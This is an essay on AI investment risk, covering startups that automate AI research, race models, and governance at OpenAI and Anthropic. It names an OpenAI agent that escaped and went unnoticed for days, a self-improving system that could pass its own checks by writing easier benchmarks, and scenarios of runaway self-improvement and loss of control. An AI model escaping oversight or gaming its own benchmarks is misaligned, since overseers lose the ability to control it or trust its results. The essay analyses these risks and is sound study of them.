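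Past scepticism about AI progress now looks mistaken. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on its own. At the time, models beat human experts on METR's self-contained research tasks for the first two hours and then fell behind. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these risks, expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and the METR report has made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely.

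Forecasts still differ widely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this report, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Shlegeris gives that about a one in three chance. Jeff Clune of Recursive Superintelligence told Schlak in July that he saw a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five. Clune was more cautious than Shlegeris even though he has a company to promote, but he spoke before METR published its findings.

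In Rodriguez's description of compounding, two years of progress at the old pace, which now take one year, would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. In the feedback model, if those two years contained four doublings of efficiency, each set of four would take half as long as the last only if r stayed at about 1.33 and neither chips nor people became a bottleneck. Nothing published shows that these conditions will hold. But the evidence does show that AI is already speeding up the work of at least one large laboratory, so an investor can't reasonably assume that full automation of that work is decades away.

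### What the startups plan and what they have said about safety

Recursive Superintelligence has the most ambitious plan. According to GV, one of the company's investors, its system is meant to find its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. The company wants to start with the science of AI, bring the system to the capability of "50,000 PhDs", and then apply it to fields such as drugs, batteries and fusion.

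The method draws on open-ended algorithms, which solve a problem, then look for a harder one, and learn from each. Clune compares this to how scientists choose their next experiment after seeing the results of the last. Four of Recursive's employees wrote a paper with him on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps the versions that do well on tests. The founders are more guarded about their current work.

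Letting a system write its own benchmarks could narrow or widen the verification gap that Yang describes. The system can raise its scores by learning more or by writing easier benchmarks, and its developers need some independent way to tell which has happened. GV mentions that the founders pioneered "rainbow teaming", which uses AI to search for many different ways to make a model misbehave, so they do have real safety experience. But GV says the system will improve itself "safely" without explaining how, or what would make the company stop.

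Clune has discussed the dangers more openly than most founders. In his published defence, he explains that he takes part because the risks are real and humanity will build the technology anyway. He doesn't say what Recursive would do if its own improvements began to accelerate. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has researched self-improving AI for more than three decades, told Schlak that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power". If Schmidhuber is right, a company that wants to avoid runaway improvement has to set its own limit.

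Discovery Loop is its own first customer, and it plans to make its improved machine-learning software the core of a system for other fields, The Indian Express (2026) reported when the company launched. The founders hope to find alternatives to the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Co-founder Oriol Vinyals said they would focus on how models come up with new ideas to try, which he said current models aren't very good at. If they succeed, they will have removed one of the main bottlenecks that still require human involvement.

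The company has also built its own systems for storing code, scheduling jobs and running coding agents. Dean says this gives it "complete control" over who or what writes each change and when and where each experiment runs. A careful company could use the same control to record everything its agents do and to stop them quickly. Dean presents it as a way to work faster, and he doesn't mention safety in his December post. The company ran 5,000 loops in the 119 days between the launch and that post, an average of 42 a day, or about one for each member of its current team. People could still check that many if the changes were small, but not a hundred times as many. Dean doesn't say in the post who checks them now.

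Mirendil plans to sell other organisations AI that does the work of an AI researcher. This would shift much of the responsibility for safety to its customers, who would decide what to improve and how carefully to test it. The product could let many customers run dangerous experiments, even if Mirendil never ran one.

### What a small company adds

Every additional developer that could set off runaway self-improvement raises the chance that at least one loses control. Suppose three large laboratories all reach full automation, each with an independent 5% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is about 14.3%, and a fourth developer with the same odds would raise it to about 18.5%. But a startup may never reach full automation. If the fourth developer is a startup with only a one in ten chance of getting there, it adds about 0.4 percentage points.

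These numbers are invented, and the real chances aren't independent, since a method that fails in one laboratory may fail in all of them. But the example shows how the big laboratories can be the main problem while this startup still adds to the danger. Even 0.4 points would be a lot of risk for one company to add if losing control meant that everyone died.

The best reason to think the startups add much less danger is that they have far less computing power than the large laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly 2,000 times the value of Recursive's cloud contract, although the two may cover different periods. The large laboratories also have models that nobody outside can use and years of experience in training. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement,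 the company's core business plan. So if the startups disappeared, the effort to automate AI research would hardly shrink.

Some of the startups' work would have happened elsewhere. Quoc Le, who led a Google project that used machine learning to build machine-learning algorithms, now does related work at Discovery Loop. Google supplies the startup with computing power for its first year and plans to collaborate with it on research. When a researcher changes companies, the new company gains about what the old one loses, unless the researcher can do more in the new job. The founders clearly believe they can. Dean says his team already runs experiments on a scale "on par with much larger organizations".

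The argument from computing power, however, holds best if progress depends on huge experiments, in which case limited chips also slow the feedback from self-improvement for everyone. The startups matter most if a clever idea can replace a great deal of hardware, and a search for new architectures might find such an idea. A runaway is also most likely in that case, because a shortage of chips would do little to stop it. So a startup probably adds little danger in most possible futures and a good deal in a few of the worst ones, a difference that an average over all of them can hide.

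Small companies may also have weaker security and oversight. A research agent at a startup needs the same access to code and models as one at a large laboratory, but the startup has fewer people to monitor it and defend the company against a hostile government. A large staff doesn't guarantee good oversight. OpenAI has far more employees and still took days to notice that its agent had escaped, and a team of 43 may understand its own systems better than a company of thousands. But Anthropic let METR examine its research for 11 weeks, and despite Anthropic's redactions, the public learned that the pace had roughly doubled. No outsider has yet verified Discovery Loop's claims.

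Even companies that use the method worry about spreading it. McCandlish said that Anthropic withheld the causes of its acceleration partly because they are commercially sensitive and partly because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which he thought would make the risks worse (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep its lead. But if it is correct, it counts strongly against selling automated AI research to anyone who will pay, and a little against open publication.

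Defenders of open research would answer that outsiders can study and criticise published methods, and that a startup adds little danger by using what everyone can already read. That was a fair defence of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, but it is weaker for companies that have stopped explaining what they do, because outsiders can't examine their work and they may be developing something rivals don't yet have.

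The startups' shortage of chips may not last. A company that found a much better way to automate research could easily find a laboratory with the hardware to use it. The company could license the method, or the laboratory could hire the people who invented it, as Google did with Mechanize's staff. Alphabet already owns part of Discovery Loop and, through GV, part of Recursive. The method might then run on some of the largest computers in the world within months.

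## Whether an investor's money changes what gets built

A company can add to the danger from AI without any one of its investors adding much to the company. Tallinn and his critics disagree about how easily other people would have replaced his money. A simple formula shows what is at stake:

added capital = sum invested × (1 − chance of replacement)

An investor who puts $10 million into an oversubscribed round adds $500,000 to the company's funding on average if there is a 95% chance that another investor would have supplied the same money. At 99%, the figure falls to $100,000, and at 50%, it rises to $5 million. Investors have to guess this chance, and a small change in the guess makes a large difference to the result.

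An investor who declines may not be fully replaced, since the next one might offer a lower price or take two months longer to sign. An investor whose name attracts others can also bring the company more money than they put in themselves.

### Where the displaced money goes

An investor who takes a place in a full round displaces another investor, who still has $10 million to invest. If the displaced investor is a venture fund that specialises in AI, it will probably put the money into another AI company. If that company also has more offers than it needs, the fund displaces someone else in turn.

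Suppose the chance of replacement, q, is 95% in every round, and a share d of the displaced money stays in AI each time. Over the whole chain, the sector gains (1 − q) ÷ (1 − q × d) of the original sum. The gain is larger if the displaced money reaches a company that couldn't otherwise have raised it.

| Displaced money that stays in AI | Added to the sector if every later round is just as crowded | Added if the next company is short of money |
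|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 50% | $0.95 million | $5.25 million |
| 90% | $3.45 million | $9.05 million |
| All | $10 million | $10 million |

In the last row, the first company gains only $0.5 million but the sector gains all $10 million. This assumes the investor's money came from outside AI. An investor who would otherwise have backed a different AI startup adds much less to the sector's total.

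There is little direct evidence about what displaced AI investors do next. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how investors affect companies, including a study of venture capital by Gompers and Lerner. In that study, when the money flowing into venture funds doubled, the valuations of their new investments rose by only 7% to 21%. If the funds invested all of the money, they bought roughly 65% to 87% more equity, so most of the extra money financed more business instead of raising prices. But the study dates from 2000, and a boom in which a few famous founders attract much of the money may work differently.

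It also matters which company gets the displaced money. In an online argument about Anthropic's later fundraising, one participant guessed that its venture investors would otherwise have backed an AI startup that didn't care about safety, and that Google would have spent its share on its own AI projects. If so, Anthropic's fundraising took money away from less careful developers. But a safety-minded investor who took a venture fund's place in the round would free that fund to back the less careful startup.

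### Anthropic's first round

The best-documented dispute about whether other investors would have supplied the same money concerns the $124 million that Anthropic raised in 2021. Ellen argued that the founders would have had a harder time starting the company without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn was certain that they would have raised just as much, and conceded at most that the investment gave them some help with recruiting. He pointed out that venture funds had backed several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI.

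Tallinn led the round, so he probably knew much more than Ellen about who else wanted to invest. But his defence of the investment depends on that, and his comparison with other companies may mislead because market conditions differed. Thinking Machines Lab's seed round, for example, came four years later, in the middle of a boom.

Several kinds of records could settle the matter:

- **Offers from venture funds.** A written offer of the same sum at an equal or better price, made before the round closed, would support Tallinn. A series of refusals would support Ellen.
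- **The allocation list.** If investors asked for more shares than they got, there was money waiting to replace anyone who dropped out.
- **The founders' notes on whom they approached.** If they never asked venture funds, a lack of offers proves little.
- **Accounts from early job candidates.** People who joined, and people who declined, could say whether the list of backers influenced them.

Nobody in the exchange produced any of these. Anthropic could probably release most of them now with little commercial harm, since the terms of a 2021 funding round can't help a competitor much.

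Even if Tallinn is right about 2021, the 2022 round was different because FTX supplied about 86% of the money, for non-voting shares. An investor who supplies most of the money is much harder to replace than one of many small investors.

### What happened when investors shunned other industries

Economists have studied this question mainly through investors who avoid companies such as polluters and tobacco makers. Selling a listed company's shares takes no cash out of the company. But if enough people sell, the share price falls, and the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer to raise new money, goes up.

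In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital. The increase depends on how much of the market's wealth the divesting investors hold, what fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of stock-market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, which raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company raising $100 million would pay about $4,400 more a year. Divesting investors would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies joining or leaving a widely followed social index, and found little effect on their share prices.

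Kölbel and colleagues describe a study in which alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned 2.5 percentage points a year more than comparable shares, which suggests that moral aversion had kept their prices low. That gap is more than 500 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Another study found that divestment over apartheid in South Africa had no discernible effect on share prices.

Even when refusing to invest lowers a company's share price, the company may not change. Kölbel and colleagues reviewed 64 studies and found no evidence that such price changes had improved companies' practices, and only partial evidence that investors' choices affect companies' growth. They found much better evidence that shareholders can change companies by asking directly. In five studies covering about 5,500 requests, companies complied between 18% and 60% of the time, less often when the change was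 expensive. Slowing down would be among the most expensive changes a shareholder could request from an AI company in a race.

Withholding money from a company might even make its behaviour worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that high-polluting firms pollute more when their cost of capital rises, while low-polluting firms hardly change. One explanation is that dirty projects tend to pay off sooner. Suppose a dirty project pays $10 million a year indefinitely, while a clean one pays $6 million next year and 4% more each year after that. If investors demand a 10% return, both are worth $100 million. If they demand 12%, the dirty project is worth about $83 million and the clean one $75 million, so the firm picks the dirty one.

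In a 2024 draft, Hartzmark and Shue found that from 2002 to 2020, the fifth of firms with the highest emissions released 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the fifth with the lowest. When a high-polluting firm's shares returned 10%, which usually makes it easier to raise money, its emissions fell by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue. That drop is larger than an average low-polluting firm's entire emissions per million dollars, but only about 0.6% of an average high-polluting firm's. Hartzmark and Shue don't claim that avoiding polluters does harm overall, and they accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would shrink a firm and its total emissions.

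An AI startup short of money might drop safety work that costs money now and brings benefits later. But it would also have less computing power for experiments. If the danger comes mainly from how quickly the company makes AI more capable, having less computing power could easily matter more than dropping the safety work.

### Why a seed round may be different

Money invested in a seed round goes to the company. Startups are also harder to substitute for one another than listed companies. Van Binsbergen, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, said that the shares of clean and dirty companies move together so closely that some investors will hold more of the dirty ones "for almost no inducement", but nobody can buy a close substitute for Discovery Loop. In the research that Kölbel and colleagues reviewed, a lack of outside finance held back small, young firms more than large, established ones.

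These differences give an investor in a typical startup more influence than a shareholder in a listed company. But the startups in this dispute are unusual, since few young companies are run by a former chief scientist of Google and offered more money than they want. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because plenty of other investors will step in. They think investors have much more effect when they fund worthwhile projects that would otherwise lose money. By that reasoning, a safety-minded investor's money would do more as a grant to safety researchers than as part of an oversubscribed funding round.

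Investors are probably easiest to replace when they buy Anthropic shares on the stock market, where their money goes to another shareholder. Buyers in Anthropic's initial public offering gave the company cash, but each was one of a great many. Investors are hardest to replace when they back a founder before anyone else has offered. Abramovitch's disputed role at Mechanize would be an example. An early backer whose support leads a hesitant founder to commit may add a company to the field.

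### How another competitor changes a race

An extra company could make AI more dangerous even if it never causes an accident, because its rivals may take more risks to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. It works as follows:

1. There are n teams, each with a random level of capability between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, from s = 0 (none) to s = 1 (total safety).
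3. Precautions slow a team down. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the teams' enmity. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

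When μ is large, the race depends mostly on skill. When μ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

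s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. Each extra team lowers every team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by being careless.

What teams know about each other also changes the result. Setting e at 0.5 in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives these risks:

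| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

In most of these cases, adding teams increases the danger. The second row is an exception because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low, and when skill matters most, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. An extra team is also harmless if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and skill matters enough, or if the teams don't mind losing to each other.

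In the model, the newcomer is as likely as any other team to be the most capable. That assumption fits a new company with billions of dollars better than a team of 43. If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters, so a startup known to be third changes nothing. It would start to matter if it caught up, or if people feared that it had.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a more detailed model in which AI companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only part of the danger it adds. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These percentages aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it. Gan also assumes that each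 new company has as much computing power as the others, which is again unrealistic for a startup. In a version where each company adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger won't restrain competitors once a race has begun. In Tan's model, a catastrophe does both players the same harm whichever of them causes it, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and waiting. The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, whereas several AI companies now sell similar products. Tan also discusses an earlier model in which players who haven't yet started racing can settle on mutual restraint if the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of winning.

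*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and reports that falling behind drove players toward the unsafe choice. Players in a game have far less at stake than AI companies do, but the result suggests that a newcomer is most likely to provoke carelessness when it overtakes a competitor.

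### Whether a careful newcomer helps

Safety-minded investors often hope that the company they fund will be more careful than its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same incentives, but their model can also include a more careful team. Suppose two ordinary teams race against a third that always takes full precautions, and no team knows its own capability or the others'. The ordinary teams have an enmity of 1 towards each other.

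| Teams in the race | Risk when μ = 1 | Risk when μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 50% | 0% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% | 33% |
| Two ordinary teams and a careful one they hate losing to | 50% | 18% |
| Two ordinary teams and a careful one they don't mind losing to | 29% | 0% |

When μ is 1, adding a careful team that the others hate losing to barely changes the risk. The new team's AI is safe whenever it wins, which happens about 4% of the time, but the other teams take slightly fewer precautions to stay ahead of it. When μ is 2, the new team wins about 23% of the time, but the others respond by taking far fewer precautions, and the risk rises from zero to 18%.

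The risk is much lower if the careful team replaces an ordinary team than if it joins the race as an extra one. With μ at 2, replacing the third ordinary team cuts the risk from 33% to 18%. So even a more careful company could make things better or worse, depending on whether a less careful company would have taken its place. Tallinn's belief that venture funds would have financed Anthropic anyway doesn't settle that question, because the same company would then have entered the race with different owners.

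A careful company could also help in ways that this model leaves out, such as sharing safety research or persuading governments to regulate. Slowing down may help less, since Gan finds that restraint by one company does much less than a rule that binds them all. Rivals may slow down too if the prize for winning is large compared with everything else they stand to lose, but they speed up if it is small. With three companies, the threshold is a prize worth three times everything else each company stands to lose.

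The risk an individual investor adds is the danger from the company multiplied by the chance that their money decides whether it exists. The invented startup adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of losing control of AI, so an investor with a 1% chance of being decisive adds 0.004 points, or 1 in 25,000. If losing control meant that everyone died, that would be about 330,000 deaths on average, and the investor's donations would have to prevent at least that much harm.

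## Whether safety-minded owners keep any control

Investors whose money a company didn't need might still do some good by making it more careful. To do that, they need power over its decisions, and they need to keep that power as the company grows, which most early investors don't.

### How investors gain and lose a say

| Instrument | What it allows | How investors lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Helping to elect directors and approve mergers | New shares dilute the votes, or the shares never carried any |
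| Board seat | Helping to hire or dismiss the chief executive and approve major plans | The term ends, a later investor bargains for the seat, or staff refuse to follow the board |
| Veto | Blocking named actions, such as a sale of the company | The holder's stake falls below a set size, or the company lists its shares |
| Information rights | Seeing accounts and plans that outsiders can't | They usually end at a listing, and knowing about a plan doesn't stop it |
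| Special share class | Holding more votes than the money invested would normally buy | The class expires, for example when its holders leave |
| Trust | Letting people with no money in the company choose directors | Owners amend or dissolve the trust, or the trustees don't use their power |

Dilution works quickly. Suppose an investor owns 20% of a startup, and four later rounds each issue enough new shares to make up 20% of the company afterwards. Each round leaves the investor with 80% of their previous percentage:

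20% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 8.2%

A veto that required a 10% stake would survive the third round, when the investor still owned 10.2%, and lapse after the fourth.

Many early investors negotiate the right to buy enough of each new round to keep their ownership percentage, but using that right gets expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own proceeds from its listing at about $79.4 billion. An investor with 20% would have needed nearly $16 billion to keep that percentage through the listing alone.

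A sale can end an investor's influence immediately. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, but he had no shares left to vote after Google bought the company in 2014.

### The board seat that came with a grant

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, tried to gain influence over OpenAI without owning any of it. In March 2017 it promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no shares to sell, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money paid for.

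The price of the board seat was low if it gave Open Philanthropy real influence, since OpenAI's backers had announced commitments of $1 billion. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky, who held the seat, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties can give a director better information, but they can also make it harder to oppose the people he oversees.

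Karnofsky left the board in 2021. While he was on it, OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Outsiders can't know what he argued for in meetings or what would have happened without him, but his seat plainly didn't keep OpenAI out of a commercial race. Ellen counts the grant among the safety community's repeated mistakes. The best argument for it is that it helped establish the idea that people worried about AI belonged on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director the year Karnofsky left, and two years later she and three colleagues used the board's greatest power to fire the CEO, Sam Altman.

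### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because they thought he had not been consistently candid with them. They had a clear legal right to do so, because the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

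Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The staff were mainly responsible for reversing the decision, with help from an investor that could employ them all. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The directors weakened their position by explaining very little, so hardly anyone outside the boardroom had a reason to take their side.

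Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, told Semafor that the crisis showed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes motivated by effective altruism, and that the world shouldn't rely on them to work as intended. Toner and McCauley similarly wrote in The Economist in 2024 that a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called for governments to regulate.

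Fried, a legal scholar, is harsher. According to Fortune (2026), he argues in a paper on directors who act as guardians of a company's mission that OpenAI's guardians hurt investors and undermined the mission they were there to protect. He thinks their attempt to increase safety probably reduced it. They lost their seats and gained nothing obvious in return, but whether safety suffered overall depends on what Altman would have done if the old board had stayed, which nobody can observe.

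The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Directors who could show staff a failed safety test might keep more of their support, but they would still be asking those employees to give up a great deal of money.

### OpenAI after the restructuring

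In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025 it decided to keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Former employees and other critics had campaigned against the plan, and the publicity probably helped, but the attorneys general, unlike the critics, could have blocked it.

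OpenAI finished the conversion in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and appoints every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. On paper, this is more control than any safety-minded investor has had over a leading AI company.

Fried doubts that much has changed. According to Fortune, Altman selected the current board himself, and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the company it controls. Fried worries for investors because he thinks these directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. Someone worried about AI has the opposite concern, that directors whom the chief executive chose will never use their veto against him, especially when they would be overruling their own decisions. Both worries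 could be right, because the law gives the directors wide powers but doesn't make them use any.

### Anthropic's largest early investor had no vote

FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so Sam Bankman-Fried had no formal say in the company, although he was its largest early backer.

FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, which turned out to protect Anthropic when FTX collapsed in November 2022. If they had, the bankruptcy estate could have used the votes or sold the shares to someone who wanted influence. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on an investment site, describes the stake as roughly 8% of the company and gives a price of $884 million from institutional buyers, which probably covers only the first of the estate's sales in 2024. The largest buyer in that sale was a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, according to court filings. Some of the buyers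 may have sold since.

When an owner with good intentions sells shares, the buyer isn't bound by those intentions or, in some cases, by the limits on the seller's voting. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, which told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that such shares will generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

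Anthropic's main answer to the problem of ownership is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, which lets people who own no stake in the company choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

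Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's outside lawyers, sets out the original plan. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority.

The trustees can't give orders to anyone at the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss Dario Amodei, though they can elect directors who might. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus also rules out authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can therefore affect a decision about a particular model only by giving advice or by having chosen the right directors well beforehand.

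The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, reviewed the trust's influence shortly before the listing and answered "Kinda" when considering whether it really elected a majority.

People who follow the company disagree about whether the trust uses its power. The Anthropic employee who keeps written grounds for resigning has defended the trust, saying that the company's leaders don't control the appointment of directors and that the trustees see reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before its release. The company also consults the trustees when it changes its safety framework. On this view, the trust is a backstop, so a lack of visible conflict may only mean that nothing has gone badly wrong.

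One critic did not dispute the trust's formal powers but thought that Anthropic's leaders had a lot of influence over how the trust used them. The critic complained that appointments came late, some trustee seats stayed empty, and nobody oversaw Anthropic full time. Press coverage after OpenAI's crisis also suggested that Anthropic was reassuring investors that nothing similar could happen there. The employee said the coverage was wrong on important points. But if staff and investors come to believe that the trust will never overrule the managers, the trustees will find it harder to do so.

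Others question the trustees' and directors' expertise. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique on a forum for effective altruists, objects that at least one trust-appointed director has shown no interest in extinction risk. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, was among the first trustees but left in 2024. The current chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* reported the newest appointment a month before the listing. Mowshowitz describes the result as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees may be very good at spotting a dishonest manager, but they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them that a model was dangerous.

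### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the framework and dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

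The company's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make things worse. It argued that if careful companies stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, and the companies that stopped could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that he didn't think Anthropic would help anyone by stopping training alone. The company also said that it couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

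Karnofsky, who had held the 2017 seat on OpenAI's board, was by then working at Anthropic. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had mentioned in earlier versions that it might relax its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. That's true, but it defends the company's honesty better than the policy's value. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing ahead, because that is when a company most wants to continue.

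Anthropic's reasoning may still be correct, and it fits Gan's finding about restraint by a single company. But safety-minded investors had good reason to see the original pledge as part of what made Anthropic different, and there is no sign that any of them had a vote on dropping it. The decision was the board's to make, after consulting the trust. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board seven weeks later, so the decision doesn't show how a trust-controlled board would have voted. There is also no public evidence that the trustees objected.

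### What the stock listing did to the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that under the old design stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The prospectus provided much of the missing information and also introduced a powerful new group of voters.

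Just before the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders control. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the ordinary vote however many shares Anthropic issues later, so the founders avoid the dilution that other early owners face. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a draft of the prospectus, quotes Anthropic's justification that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

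Everyone else who holds ordinary voting shares, including Tallinn if he has kept his, splits the other 49.9% of the vote. The investor in the dilution example, left with 8.2% of those shares, would cast about 4.1% of the total vote. Outside shareholders could decide something only if the founders disagreed. According to Popular AI, when most of the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

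The board has seven seats. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the directors, still a majority. But according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, the trust chooses only three directors on its own. It nominates the fourth, who could break a tie, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are expected to control the committee.

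Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), another Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust's formal control of the board therefore lets a founder sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's fourth director.

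The founders can also help to abolish the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Because any one founder can block abolition, the rule protects the trust well against Amazon, Google or a hostile buyer, but less well in a dispute with the founders. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if the trustees and founders disagreed about delaying a model for more tests, the founders and employees could ally and "neutralize" the trustees' control.

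Employees other than the founders vote on such matters through another special class of shares. Mowshowitz says they receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives the most votes to those who have promised to give away much of their wealth, in many cases probably to AI safety. They may be the closest thing Anthropic has to safety-minded owners with a real check on its founders.

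Anthropic's employees also have a lot to lose. NPR estimates that the company's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its equity, about $44 million each on average. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper. OpenAI's staff had much less at stake when they forced their board to back down.

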